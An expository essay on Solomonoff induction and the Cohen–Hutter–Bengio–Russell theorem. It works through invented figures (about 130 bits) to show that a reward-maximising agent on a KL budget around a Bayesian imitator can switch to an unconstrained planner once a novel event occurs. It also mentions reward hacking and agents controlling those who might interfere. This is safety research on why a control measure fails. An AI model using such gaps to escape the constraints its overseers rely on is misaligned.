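# Unlikely actions under a universal prior: Bayesian prediction in novel situations and the agents that optimise against it

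## How a universal predictor learns, and how an agent is tied to it

Solomonoff induction is a general method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. Ray Solomonoff set it out in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The method considers every pattern that a computer program can generate, gives each a starting probability that shrinks as the program gets longer, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. No real machine can run it exactly, but theorists treat it as the ideal case of a learner that rules out none of these patterns in advance.

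Keeping every possibility open becomes a problem when a predictor learns to imitate a group of trusted people from a record of their behaviour. In a situation those people never met, the imitator cannot rule out actions they would never take, so it gives each of them some probability, with the most going to the simple ones. A pure imitator would seldom take these actions. But a separate agent, built to maximise a reward and constrained only to act roughly as the imitator would, may find that some of them bring high reward while adding little to its measured departure from the imitator. We first need some formal tools to calculate how much probability these actions keep and how far an agent must depart from the imitator to exploit it.

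### Actions, observations and programs

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, set the problem up as a single stream, a₁o₁a₂o₂…, with no episodes or resets. Actions alternate with observations, and every symbol comes from the same finite alphabet. A predictive model takes the stream so far and returns a probability for each possible next symbol, as a language model does for text. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each symbol in it.

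The first k actions come from a demonstrator, which is a trusted policy such as a sample of people. A policy is any rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action given the history. Cohen and colleagues call a demonstrator "trusted" if it avoids the particular outcomes that the designers fear, even if it has plenty of other faults. A Bayesian predictor that has those k actions as its data is a Bayesian imitator of the demonstrator.

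Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, regression and concept learning can all be rephrased as sequence prediction, and that good prediction does not require identifying the true model.

The theory measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by program length. It fixes a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and defines the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x as the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine output x. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, contrasts a string of one million ones, which a few words describe completely, with a random string, whose shortest description lists it bit by bit. The definition extends to other computable objects. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and for a set, it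 is the length of the shortest program that tells members from non-members. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant, but that constant can matter a good deal to an agent.

A hypothesis, in this theory, is itself a program: it reads the history and yields probabilities for the next symbol. Strictly, it yields a semi-distribution, whose total may fall short of 1, because some programs run for ever on some histories and never produce an output. The universal prior gives a hypothesis ν the weight

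w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Ten extra bits of program therefore cut the starting weight by a factor of 1,024. The weights add up to at most 1 because the machine accepts only programs from a prefix-free list, in which no complete program is the beginning of another. If the machine's input is a series of fair coin flips, the chance that it reads a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n). It can read only one program, so these chances add up to at most 1.

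The coin flips give another way to define the same predictor. The universal probability of a string is the chance that the machine, running on random bits, produces output that begins with that string. Hutter explains that this probability agrees, up to a constant factor, with a weighted average over all the hypotheses.

### The Bayes mixture, in numbers

That weighted average is the Bayes mixture, ξ. To a history x it assigns

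ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis in the class. For the next symbol, ξ averages the hypotheses' predictions using their posterior weights. A posterior weight is the prior weight times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data so far, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1.

An example with three hypotheses shows the arithmetic. At each step, a demonstrator presses a left button (L) or a right button (R). The hypothesis class contains "always L", with a program of 1 bit, and "alternate, starting with L" and "flip a fair coin", with programs of 2 bits each. Real programs are longer, but these lengths make the prior weights sum to exactly 1. The demonstrator presses L, then R, then L.

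| | Prior | After L | After L, R | After L, R, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "always L" | 1/2 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of "alternate" | 1/4 | 2/7 | 4/5 | 8/9 |
| Weight of "fair coin" | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| Probability that ξ gives to L next | 7/8 | 9/14 | 9/10 | 1/18 |

The coin hypothesis loses weight after the first press because it assigned L a probability of 1/2, while the other two hypotheses assigned L a probability of 1. The press of R refutes "always L", whose weight then stays at 0 because each later update only multiplies it. After three presses, ξ assigns 17/18 to R and 1/18 to L, and the 1/18 comes entirely from the coin hypothesis. If the demonstrator always alternates, the probability that ξ assigns to a repeated press shrinks with every press but never reaches 0.

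### Why exclude nothing

The data in the table eliminated "always L". A prior weight of zero would have eliminated it before any data came in, and no later evidence could have restored it. Hutter illustrates this danger with a Bayesian who spreads a uniform prior density over the fraction of ravens that are black. This prior gives zero probability to the fraction being exactly 1, so the probability that all ravens are black stays at zero however many black ravens the Bayesian observes.

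In Hutter's reconstruction, Solomonoff's construction avoids this by combining two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation consistent with the data, so every hypothesis gets a positive weight. William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest, so hypotheses with longer programs get less weight. A large class of hypotheses also makes the guarantees of Bayesian learning apply more widely, because they assume that the process behind the data belongs to the class. Hutter notes that the class of all computable distributions is large enough to include all of today's valid theories in physics.

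Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that anyone who calls such a predictor universal is still committed to the view that we only ever meet computably generated sequences, a view he finds hard to evaluate. This assumption is fairly mild here, because the argument mostly concerns what goes wrong even when the demonstrator belongs to the class.

### Dominance and the learning guarantee

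The guarantee rests on one elementary fact. No term in the sum that defines ξ(x) is negative. Drop every term except the one for some hypothesis μ, and what remains cannot exceed the total:

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x), for every history x and every μ in the class.

This property is called dominance. In the button example, "alternate" gives the history L, R, L a probability of 1, so ξ must give it at least 1/4; the actual figure is 9/32. However long the alternation continues, ξ's probability for the entire history never drops below 1/4. The predictor's total surprise, measured as the logarithm of 1/ξ(x), is therefore at most 2 bits, even over an infinite future. The first three presses account for 1.83 of those bits.

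A demonstrator who acts partly at random calls for an average. The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the expected value of log(P(x)/Q(x)) when P generates x. Roughly, it measures how badly Q underrates the things that P really produces. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with 1 bit equal to about 0.693 nats. Dominance implies that μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/w(μ) on any history that μ can produce. Take logarithms, average over the histories that μ generates, and the result is

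KL(μ‖ξ) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

Under the universal prior, the right-hand side equals K(μ) ln 2 nats, or K(μ) bits. It does not depend on the length of the history, so the bound covers the whole future. The logarithm turns the product of step-by-step probabilities into a sum, so the left-hand side is the expected sum of the divergences at individual steps. If the shortest program for the demonstrator's behaviour is 1,000 bits long, the imitator's total divergence over an endless lifetime is at most 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. Because this total is finite, the expected divergence per step tends to zero, and the imitator's predictions converge on the demonstrator's.

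Hutter adds that no prior that a short program can compute improves on this bound by more than a constant. Sterkenburg argues that dominance makes the predictor reliable, and the derivation above supports this because it uses only the fact that w(μ) is positive. Occam's razor therefore does not explain the predictor's success, though the preference for short programs does determine how large the bound is for each hypothesis.

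### An ideal that no program can reach

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, adapted from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor of bits, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Since ξ learns every computable sequence, ξ cannot be computable.

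A computer can approximate ξ, though awkwardly. The mathematician Leonid Levin widened the class to hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approach steadily from below. A program can then approximate the mixture's probability for a whole history in the same way, but not its prediction of the next symbol. Estimates of that prediction converge in the limit with longer computation, but they aren't guaranteed to improve from one stage to the next.

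Researchers disagree about how much incomputability matters. Solomonoff, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, maintained in 2009 that it does not hinder practical prediction at all, and Hutter treats ξ as a gold standard that practitioners must approximate crudely. Sterkenburg replies that any computable procedure for cutting the approximation short loses the universality that made ξ attractive. Cohen and colleagues concede that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, but use it as a formal model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning. They think that if it fails, people should be wary of systems that come closer to it. Theorems about ξ therefore describe an idealisation, and experiments are needed to determine whether neural networks behave similarly.

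### Which way the guarantee points

The expectation in KL(μ‖ξ) is over histories that μ generates. If μ is the demonstrator, the imitator's forecasts therefore keep improving for as long as the demonstrator chooses the actions. Once another agent chooses them, it may produce histories that the demonstrator never would, and these have no weight in the expectation.

Sterkenburg derives a companion result showing that, on every sequence, the total log loss of ξ (its summed surprise) exceeds that of μ by at most log(1/w(μ)). But if μ gives a sequence probability zero, μ's log loss is infinite, so the result places no limit on the loss of ξ. Dominance sets only a lower bound on ξ(x), so ξ may give an action far more probability than the demonstrator does.

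The same asymmetry appears between the two directions of KL divergence. For example, a demonstrator working as a clerk, who can either file or shred each form, might shred one in a million, while an imitator with limited data gives shredding a probability of one in ten.

| | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL(demonstrator‖imitator) | 0.152 | 0.105 |
| KL(imitator‖demonstrator) | 1.52 | 1.06 |

The upper row, the only one the learning guarantee bounds, weights each action's log-ratio by the demonstrator's probability of taking that action. The demonstrator files almost every form, and the two policies nearly agree on filing, with a log-ratio of log₂(1/0.9), or 0.152 bits. They disagree hugely about shredding, but this adds almost nothing at a weight of one in a million. The lower row uses the imitator's probabilities instead, so shredding has a weight of one tenth. Its log-ratio there is log₂(100,000),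 or 16.6 bits, which contributes 1.66 bits, and filing subtracts 0.14 bits. If the demonstrator never shredded, the upper figure would barely change, but the lower one would be infinite.

### Maximising reward on a KL budget

Designers can rarely write down a reward that matches what they want, and a strong optimiser tends to exploit the difference. Cohen and colleagues mention simulated humanoids that were supposed to learn to walk but developed bizarre ways of moving, and policies that scored well by exploiting errors in a simulator. They also cite theoretical work in which near-maximal reward is a bad sign, because the surest way to keep reward high permanently includes controlling anyone who might interfere.

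A popular remedy lets the agent pursue reward only within a set distance of familiar behaviour. The designers choose a base policy β and a KL budget b. The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

KL(π‖β) ≤ b.

This is KL-regularised optimisation. In the version that Cohen and colleagues study, the divergence accumulates over all the agent's actions up to a horizon, taking the worst case over what the agent might observe. If π is choosing the actions, the divergence is the expected amount of evidence an onlooker would gather that π, rather than β, is choosing them. The agent also needs a model of the world to forecast its rewards. Here ξ also serves as that model, with separate posterior weights for actions and for observations.

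An agent that is certain to take an action uses log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of its budget if β takes that action one time in ten, 19.9 bits if β takes it one time in a million, and infinitely many if β never takes it. An agent with a finite budget therefore cannot take any action that β never takes. The budget also makes the agent give up some reward, which is the intention if the highest rewards come from behaviour that nobody wants. Developers use the same method when they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. They train the model to get a higher reward, while a KL term keeps it close to the original, purely predictive model.

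This is reassuring when β is the demonstrator itself, but designers usually have only a learned imitation, and the protection is weaker when ξ is the base policy. The budget keeps KL(π‖ξ) small and the learning guarantee limits KL(demonstrator‖ξ), but safety depends on KL(π‖demonstrator), and Cohen and colleagues prove that no bound on it follows from the other two. In the clerk example, if the demonstrator never shreds a form, the imitator shreds one in ten, and the agent copies the imitator exactly, then the agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is 0.105 nats, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. How serious this problem is for a universal predictor depends on how much probability ξ actually gives to events that have never appeared in its data.

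## A long run of zeros: how likely is a one?

The simplest record that leaves something unseen is a run of identical symbols. Suppose that a predictor has received n zeros, written 0ⁿ, and nothing else. The hypothesis "always zero" fits this record perfectly, yet the universal predictor ξ still expects a one as the next symbol with probability

ξ(1 | 0ⁿ) ≈ 2^(−K(n)).

Here K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n, and ≈ means "equal up to a constant factor that does not depend on n". *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) proves this with the symbols swapped, so that each 1 stands for a black raven or a sunrise and the 0 stands for the first exception. The probability of an exception therefore depends on the length of the shortest program that outputs n, the length of the run. A longer run makes an exception less likely only if the new length takes a longer program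 to describe.

### Why the probability is no smaller

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) compares two short Python programs. One is a two-line loop that prints zeros forever. The other uses a counter to print ten zeros before it switches to ones. Changing the number in the counter is enough to move the switch. A program that prints n zeros and then a one therefore needs K(n) bits to specify n, plus a fixed c bits for the loop and print instructions.

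This program is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. Its weight is at least 2^(−K(n)−c), and it gives the string 0ⁿ1 probability 1, so by dominance ξ(0ⁿ1) is at least 2^(−K(n)−c). The probability of a one after the run is ξ(0ⁿ1) divided by ξ(0ⁿ). Since ξ(0ⁿ) is at most 1, this probability is also at least 2^(−K(n)−c).

Hutter's proof works for any history. He takes every program that prints the observed symbols and puts the same K(n) + c bits in front of each. The added bits run the original program up to the present moment, print a different symbol and stop. Each extended program has 2^(−K(n)−c) times the weight of its original, so together they have that fraction of the total weight of the programs that fit the data. More evidence for a rule cannot reduce the probability of a break below this fraction, which shrinks only when the present moment becomes harder to describe.

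### Why the probability is no larger

The probability that the first 1 comes after exactly n zeros is P(n) = ξ(0ⁿ1). These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and only a few values of n can have a high probability. This bound doesn't rule out a high probability at an isolated n that has no short description, so the proof still has to show that n has a short program whenever P(n) is high.

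A theorem in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* fills this gap. It covers every distribution over the natural numbers that a program can approximate from below, and P is one of these. For any such distribution, some constant multiple of 2^(−K(n)) is at least as large as the distribution at every n. The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) constructs a code for the numbers:

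1. A program computes better and better lower estimates of all the P(n) in parallel. Whenever it finds that a power of one half, such as 1/8, is smaller than P(n), it cuts a piece half that long from the interval between 0 and 1 and labels the piece n.
2. The pieces labelled n have a total length of less than P(n). Since the P(n) add up to at most 1, all the pieces fit.
3. A string of bits also picks out a part of the interval. The first bit selects the left or right half, the next bit selects half of that, and so on. A string that leads to a part lying inside a piece labelled n can serve as a name for n.
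4. The largest piece labelled n has a length of at least P(n)/4, and some string leads to a part at least a quarter as long as the piece. The name therefore needs at most log₂(1/P(n)) + 4 bits.

If ξ gave a probability of one in a thousand to a first one after exactly n zeros, n would have a name of at most 14 bits in this code. K(n) can exceed the length of the name only by the fixed length of the decoding program, so P(n) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). The probability of a one after the run is P(n) divided by ξ(0ⁿ). Since ξ(0ⁿ) never falls below the prior weight of "always zero", the same upper bound holds for this probability, with a larger constant.

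The upper bound is much weaker for more complicated sequences. Hutter's general version multiplies 2^(−K(n)) by 2^(2Km), where Km is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the observed sequence. If Km is 1,000 bits, the bound is uninformative until K(n) exceeds 2,000 bits, which requires an n of roughly 600 digits. Hutter calls the result weak and says it is essentially the only bound on a single prediction that he could derive for the universal class. The lower bound, however, is equally strong for every sequence.

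### A comparison with Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a much older answer to the same question. He treated each symbol as a toss of a coin with an unknown bias and spread his prior evenly over all possible biases. After n zeros, the probability of a one is then 1/(n + 2). Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

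A comparison needs values for K(n), which no program can compute. A program can find shorter and shorter descriptions of a number, but it cannot confirm that it has found the shortest. Hutter estimates that log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant, are enough to write out any n. The second term covers the bits needed to mark the end of the number. The table below rounds this estimate up, leaves out the constant, and adds an arbitrary 5 bits for an instruction that raises one number to the power of another.

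| Zeros so far | Description of n | Assumed K(n) | 2^(−K(n)) | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 to the 6th | 18 bits | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,043,729 | written out in full | 29 bits | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,048,576 | 2 to the 20th | 15 bits | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Between the last two rows, Laplace's probability changes by less than half a percent, while 2^(−K(n)) rises by a factor of about 16,000. It goes from about 1/500 of Laplace's probability at n = 1,043,729 to 32 times Laplace's probability at n = 2^20.

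These figures are only illustrations. The true probability lies between two multiples of 2^(−K(n)), and nobody knows either multiple. The number 1,043,729 was chosen because it has no obvious pattern. Nobody can be certain that it has no short description, but this is likely because few numbers have one. The values of 2^(−K(n)) add up to at most 1, so at most 32,768 numbers can have a complexity of 15 bits or less, which is at most one in 32 of the numbers up to 2^20.

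The choice of universal computer is a more serious difficulty. Neth points out that what counts as simple depends on which operations are basic in the programming language. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, a sequence that switches from zeros to ones can have a shorter program than an endless sequence of zeros. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Neth concludes that a Solomonoff prior does not guarantee that another zero is highly probable after a long run of zeros.

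This is compatible with Hutter's theorem because the two results choose the machine and the run in opposite orders. On a fixed machine, K(n) eventually exceeds any limit as the run grows, so the probability of a one tends to zero. But for any given run, we can find a machine on which its length has a very short program. Sterkenburg makes the same point about complexity: two machines chosen after a particular sequence can give it complexities that differ by any amount. Even an ordinary change of machine could outweigh the differences in the table. If a translation program between two machines takes 100 bits, the bounds allow their probabilities to differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10³⁰.

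Hutter accepts that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. He suggests putting all our scientific knowledge before the data, so that the predictor never works from a short sequence. This makes the choice among reasonable machines matter less, but we still would not know which numbers are simple for a given machine.

### The total is finite, but the timing is open

Laplace's rule assigns a probability to a one at each step of an unbroken run of zeros. These probabilities add up to about 13.4 over the first million steps and about 20.3 over the first billion, and the total grows without limit.

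Under ξ, the probabilities of a one add up to a finite total over an endless run of zeros. If p is the probability of a zero at some step, the probability of a one is at most 1 − p, which never exceeds −ln p, the predictor's surprise at the zero in nats. Dominance limits the total surprise to ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of "always zero". If that hypothesis has a 10-bit program, the probabilities of a one sum to at most 6.93. They therefore become small at most steps, and Hutter notes that 2^(−K(n)) is at most 1/n for most n.

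The finite total limits how often the probability of a one can be high. With a total of 6.93, it can reach 1% at no more than 693 steps. The bound does not identify those steps, and Hutter stresses that such totals give no guarantee about the next symbol. The 2^(−K(n)) result shows that the probability rises again whenever the length of the run is easy to describe. These peaks get lower very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest lengths still to come hardly grows. With the table's assumptions, K(n) at 2 to the 30th is 16 bits, so the peak there is still half as high as at 2 to the 20th, although the run is about a thousand times longer.

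Hutter also cites a bound on the errors still to come after n observations. He imagines a sequence that repeats one picture whose shortest description is a million bits long. The bound on the whole sequence allows up to a million errors, most of which could only be about the picture's content. After the predictor has seen the picture once, the bound on future errors is a small constant. This bound also limits a total, summed over all future steps, so it cannot rule out an error at the next step.

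Hutter considers a prior under which the probability of an exception falls faster. It puts half its weight on the hypothesis that every symbol is the same as those seen so far, and spreads the other half evenly, as Laplace did. After n identical symbols, the probability of an exception is 1/(n + 2)², or about 10⁻¹² after a million. The universal predictor's probability cannot fall that low. By the estimate of K(n) used above, and again ignoring constants, it is at least about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ after about a million symbols, whether or not the exact number is simple.

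### Why a pure predictor should keep some doubt

Hutter admits that it looks odd to expect a break more on day 1,048,576 (2^20) than on day 1,043,729, but thinks it is not completely absurd, because exceptions sometimes fall at simple points. For example, programmers expected major software failures on 1 January 2000, and eclipses interrupt ordinary days on a schedule that a short program can compute. The number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two, and the number of petals on some flowers follows the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it.

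On most simple dates, nothing unusual happens, and the finite total already allows for this. Hutter reads the predictor's output as a reason to be more prepared on such days, but not to expect a surprise. The peaks also depend on knowing the exact count, and nobody knows how many ravens ornithologists have seen. If the count could be any of 2,000 neighbouring numbers, a peak at one of them adds only about 1/2,000 of its height to the averaged prediction.

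The stronger argument for keeping these hypotheses is that they let a predictor learn when exceptions will come. Neth calls a probability function "open-minded" if it gives every finite sequence a probability above zero. Laplace's rule passes this test, but its hypotheses include only coins with a fixed bias, so it can never learn that an exception comes on schedule. Suppose a device prints a one at every 65,536th step, when its internal counter overflows, and a zero at all other steps. Laplace's rule eventually learns the right frequency and gives a one a probability of about 1/65,536 at every step. It never learns to predict when the next one will come, so it incurs about 17 bits of surprise in every overflow cycle.

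The universal predictor includes the hypothesis "a one at every 65,536th step" from the start, as any predictor must in order to learn it. On the table's assumptions, the number 65,536, which is 2 to the 16th, takes 14 bits to describe. If the rest of the program takes 20 bits, the predictor's total surprise over the endless sequence is at most 34 bits, about as much as Laplace's rule accumulates in two cycles.

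If a one never comes, the universal predictor loses little by giving it some probability at each step. With a 10-bit program for "always zero", the predictor's total surprise on an endless run of zeros is at most 10 bits, which includes this loss. Such a small loss is worth accepting when the predictor's forecasts don't influence which symbol comes next.

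## An imitator meets an unprecedented event: the theorem of Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell

An agent on a KL budget breaks this condition, because it chooses the next symbol itself and the forecasts determine how much of the budget each choice uses. Cohen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the KL divergence such an agent needs to reach almost the highest reward it can expect. The limit applies from the moment something happens for the first time. It consists mostly of the lengths of a few programs and does not grow with each further action.

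### The agent and its task

Trusted people take the first k actions, and ξ learns to predict them. Then an agent takes over. Its designers give it a utility function U, which takes the whole history up to a final step m and returns a score between 0 and 1. If rewards arrive with the observations, U might add them up and rescale the total. The value of a policy π, written V(π), is the score the agent expects on average if π chooses all the remaining actions. V* is the highest value that policies can reach, or approach arbitrarily closely, from the present history.

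As before, ξ is both the agent's world model and its base policy. The base policy keeps learning after the people have left, updating its weights on each of the agent's actions as if the demonstrator had taken it.

In this theorem, an event is any set of histories that a program can recognise. "More than a million actions have passed" is an event, and so is "the clerk has received a form in Icelandic". An event E is unprecedented at time t if the history at time t belongs to E and no earlier stage of it did. The term is much broader here than in everyday speech, since an unprecedented event can be trivial or unrelated to the agent's task.

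### What the theorem states

Cohen and colleagues gave the theorem the title "Little constraint in novel situations". Let h be the history at the moment when E first happens, and pick any target v below V*. Then there is a policy π for which

V(π) > v and KL(π‖ξ) < Δ bits,

where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d and u = v × ξ(h).

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. K(u) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number u, which the proof needs as a stopping point. The constant d depends on the universal computer but is the same for every U, E and history.

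The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, but an agent with a budget of at least Δ bits can choose it. The policy the agent ends up choosing must therefore also have a value above v, so the agent can still get close to the maximum value within its budget.

How well the demonstrator behaved does not directly affect the result, because K(U), K(E) and d are the same whether the demonstrator was scrupulous or reckless.

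### A planner with a target

The proof starts from a planner, a program that searches for policies that score highly on U. No program can find the exact optimum, because the world model ξ is incomputable. The planner runs more and more hypotheses for longer and longer, tests policies against them, and keeps a running estimate of each policy's value. These estimates rise towards the true values and never decrease.

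At some point the planner has to act, but it cannot compute how far its best estimate is below the maximum. Cohen and colleagues solve this by writing a target value into the program. The planner searches until it finds a policy whose estimated value exceeds the target, and it follows that policy from then on. The search ends after a finite time if the target is below the maximum, and otherwise never ends.

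The target is u rather than v because a program can approximate ξ's probability for a whole history with steadily rising lower bounds, but cannot do the same for ξ's predictions. The planner therefore uses the joint probability of the past and the future, without dividing by the probability of the past. This multiplies every value by the same factor, ξ(h), so the ranking of policies doesn't change, but the target must be multiplied by ξ(h) too. Cohen and colleagues write this factor as the probability of the whole history, but it includes only the probability of the observations, because the world model doesn't have to predict anyone's actions.

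### A switching copy of every hypothesis

Cohen and colleagues start with any program s that computes one of ξ's hypotheses and build a switching hypothesis s′ from it. s′ runs s and gives the same predictions until E happens, then runs the planner and predicts that the demonstrator will do what the planner would do.

Besides s itself, the new program needs four pieces:

- a test for the event, which takes K(E) bits
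- the utility function that the planner maximises, which takes K(U) bits
- the target at which the planner stops searching, which takes K(u) bits
- the search procedure and the instruction to switch, which are the same for every s and account for the d bits.

The program s′ is therefore less than Δ bits longer than s. Since the universal prior halves a program's weight for each added bit, s′ starts with more than 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.

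The record of the demonstrator's behaviour does not change this ratio. Until E happens, s and s′ assign the same probability to every action in the record, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factors. This step depends on E being new. If E had happened earlier, s′ would have predicted the planner's actions from that point on, and the people's real actions would have lowered its weight relative to that of s.

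A hypothesis that predicted the planner from the first action would have lost weight in this way. If it gave each of the people's actions half the probability that s gave, its weight would have fallen by a factor of 2^1000 relative to s after a thousand actions. The button example in the first section shows the same contrast. A single press of R eliminated "always L", but the hypothesis "alternate for three presses, then always press L" would have fitted L, R, L perfectly, so before the fourth press the data would have supported it as strongly as "alternate".

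### Adding up the copies

The weights add up as they did in Hutter's proof about breaks in a sequence, so the switching copies together have a posterior weight of more than 2^(−Δ). This step holds whichever hypothesis predicted the people best, and even if none described them correctly.

After E, all the copies make the same predictions, because they all run the same planner. Write π* for the planner's policy. For any sequence of actions a from now until the final step, and any sequence of observations o, the mixture must satisfy

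ξ(a | h, o) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × π*(a | h, o).

The ratio of π* to ξ is therefore at most 2^Δ, so its base-2 logarithm is at most Δ. KL(π*‖ξ) is the average of this logarithm over the actions that π* produces, so it is at most Δ bits. This bound holds for every sequence of observations, including the worst case, to which the agent's budget applies.

### The learning guarantee, with the planner as the pupil's model

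This inequality is dominance again, with the planner in the demonstrator's place and Δ in the place of K(μ).

The average is now over histories that the planner generates, and the budget measures the agent's divergence in this same direction. The imitator would quickly learn to predict any computable policy, including a reward-seeking one, if it observed that policy's actions. Designers want this flexibility while the imitator is learning from people, but it becomes a weakness when they use the imitator to restrain another agent.

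Using ξ instead of a fixed base policy makes a large difference even when no action is strange. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a coin to choose between two equally good tools. An agent that always takes the left tool diverges from the demonstrator's true policy by 1 bit per choice, or a million bits over a million choices. Its total divergence from ξ is at most the length of the extra program that describes its habit, because ξ soon assigns the left tool a probability close to 1.

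### An example with a cost of 130 bits

Invented figures for the four terms show how the arithmetic works.

| Term | What the bits describe | Assumed length |
|---|---|---|
| K(U) | How to score a history | 20 bits |
| K(E) | How to recognise the event | 15 bits |
| K(u) | The planner's target | 45 bits |
| d | The search procedure and the switch | 50 bits |
| Δ | Total | 130 bits |

The total is about 90 nats. If the agent takes a million actions after the event, the average is about 0.00009 nats per action. A limit averaging 0.001 nats per action would allow 1,000 nats over those million actions, about 11 times what the agent needs, even though its designers might think the limit was strict.

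The agent uses more of its bits on some actions than on others. Suppose that the switching copies begin with a combined weight of exactly 2^(−130), the planner has one definite action for each situation, and all the other hypotheses together give each planned action a probability of 1/1,024.

| Planned actions taken | Weight of the switching copies | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^(−130) | 0 bits |
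| 5 | 2^(−80) | 50 bits |
| 12 | 0.1% | 120 bits |
| 13 | 50% | 129 bits |
| 14 | 99.9% | just under 130 bits |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | just under 130 bits |

Each of the first 12 actions adds about 10 bits to the total. Each one is also evidence for the switching copies, which predicted it with certainty, so it multiplies their weight relative to the other hypotheses by 1,024. After 13 actions, the copies have as much weight as all the other hypotheses combined. From then on, the imitator predicts the planner's next move, and the remaining 999,987 actions together add less than 1 bit.

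If designers set the budget below 130 bits, the theorem no longer guarantees the agent a value close to the maximum. But when the event happens, the agent could still follow the planner with a probability of 10% and the imitator otherwise. The KL divergence of this mixture from the imitator is at most the weighted average of the two policies' divergences. The planner's divergence is at most 130 bits and the imitator's divergence from itself is 0, so the mixture's divergence is at most 13 bits. On these figures, a budget of 13 bits still allows the agent a 10% chance of carrying out the whole plan.

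The figure for K(U) is the most doubtful. A short program is plausible if rewards arrive with the observations, because U then only has to add them up, while the world model forecasts them. The program must also specify the final step, which takes few bits for a round number such as a million. But some developers score an agent's behaviour with a trained neural network. If the planner had to contain a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, K(U) could reach 16 billion bits. The theorem would still hold, but no designer would set a budget near that size, so it would give little reason to worry about that U.

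### Whether a longer record raises the cost

Cohen and colleagues present the bound as independent of k, the number of actions that the people supplied. K(U), K(E) and d are independent of k, but K(u) is not strictly so, because u contains the factor ξ(h), which shrinks as the history grows.

We can write ξ(h) as 2^(−L), where L is the code length of the history, the number of bits that an ideal compression program based on ξ would need to store it. Every observation to which ξ assigned a probability below 1 adds to L. In binary, u begins with about L zeros after the point, and the planner's program has to specify the number of zeros before it can give the digits that follow.

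The target needs few digits after its leading zeros, because the theorem allows any target below the maximum and we can choose one that is easy to write down. A binary number with eight significant digits can always come within 1% of the maximum, and since the first of those digits is always 1, this takes 7 bits. Encoding the number of zeros takes about log₂ L + 2 log₂ log₂ L bits, by the same estimate used for K(n) in the second section. The table shows the sum of these two lengths, leaving out constants.

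| Code length of the history, L | Bits to specify L | Bits for the digits | Approximate K(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million bits | 38 | 7 | 45 bits |
| 300 billion bits | 49 | 7 | 56 bits |

The 45 bits in the example above thus correspond to a history with a code length of 300 million bits. A history a thousand times as long raises the total from 130 to 141 bits. To add 100 bits to the total by lengthening the history, the designers would have to make it about 10²⁹ times as long.

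How much k affects the cost depends on the people's surroundings. If the surroundings keep producing unpredictable observations, L grows roughly in proportion to k, and K(u) roughly with the logarithm of k. If a program can predict every observation exactly, dominance keeps L below a fixed limit, and the cost does not depend on k.

Even the logarithmic growth may be an artifact of the construction. The planner can read the history, so it could estimate ξ(h) if its program included a good model of the environment. Suppose a program of K(μ) bits computes μ, the true probabilities of the observations. Dominance limits how far ξ(h) can fall below μ(h), and ξ(h) is unlikely to be much higher than μ(h), so the planner's program would only need to specify the remaining difference between them. The resulting bound would include K(μ), which may well be larger than the term it replaces, but the bound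 would almost certainly not grow with k.

### A slip in the units

The proof gives a bound of Δ bits, or Δ × ln 2 nats, but the 2024 preprint states it as Δ divided by log 2. If the logarithm is natural, the preprint's formula converts 130 bits to 188 nats, while the proof gives 90. If the logarithm is base 2, log 2 equals 1 and the two versions agree.

The slip makes the stated bound about twice as loose as the proof allows, so the theorem as printed in the preprint is still true. Cohen and colleagues published the work in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), with the same abstract as the preprint. The abstract concludes that the KL constraint stops being reliable for an advanced agent, and this conclusion does not depend on a factor of two.

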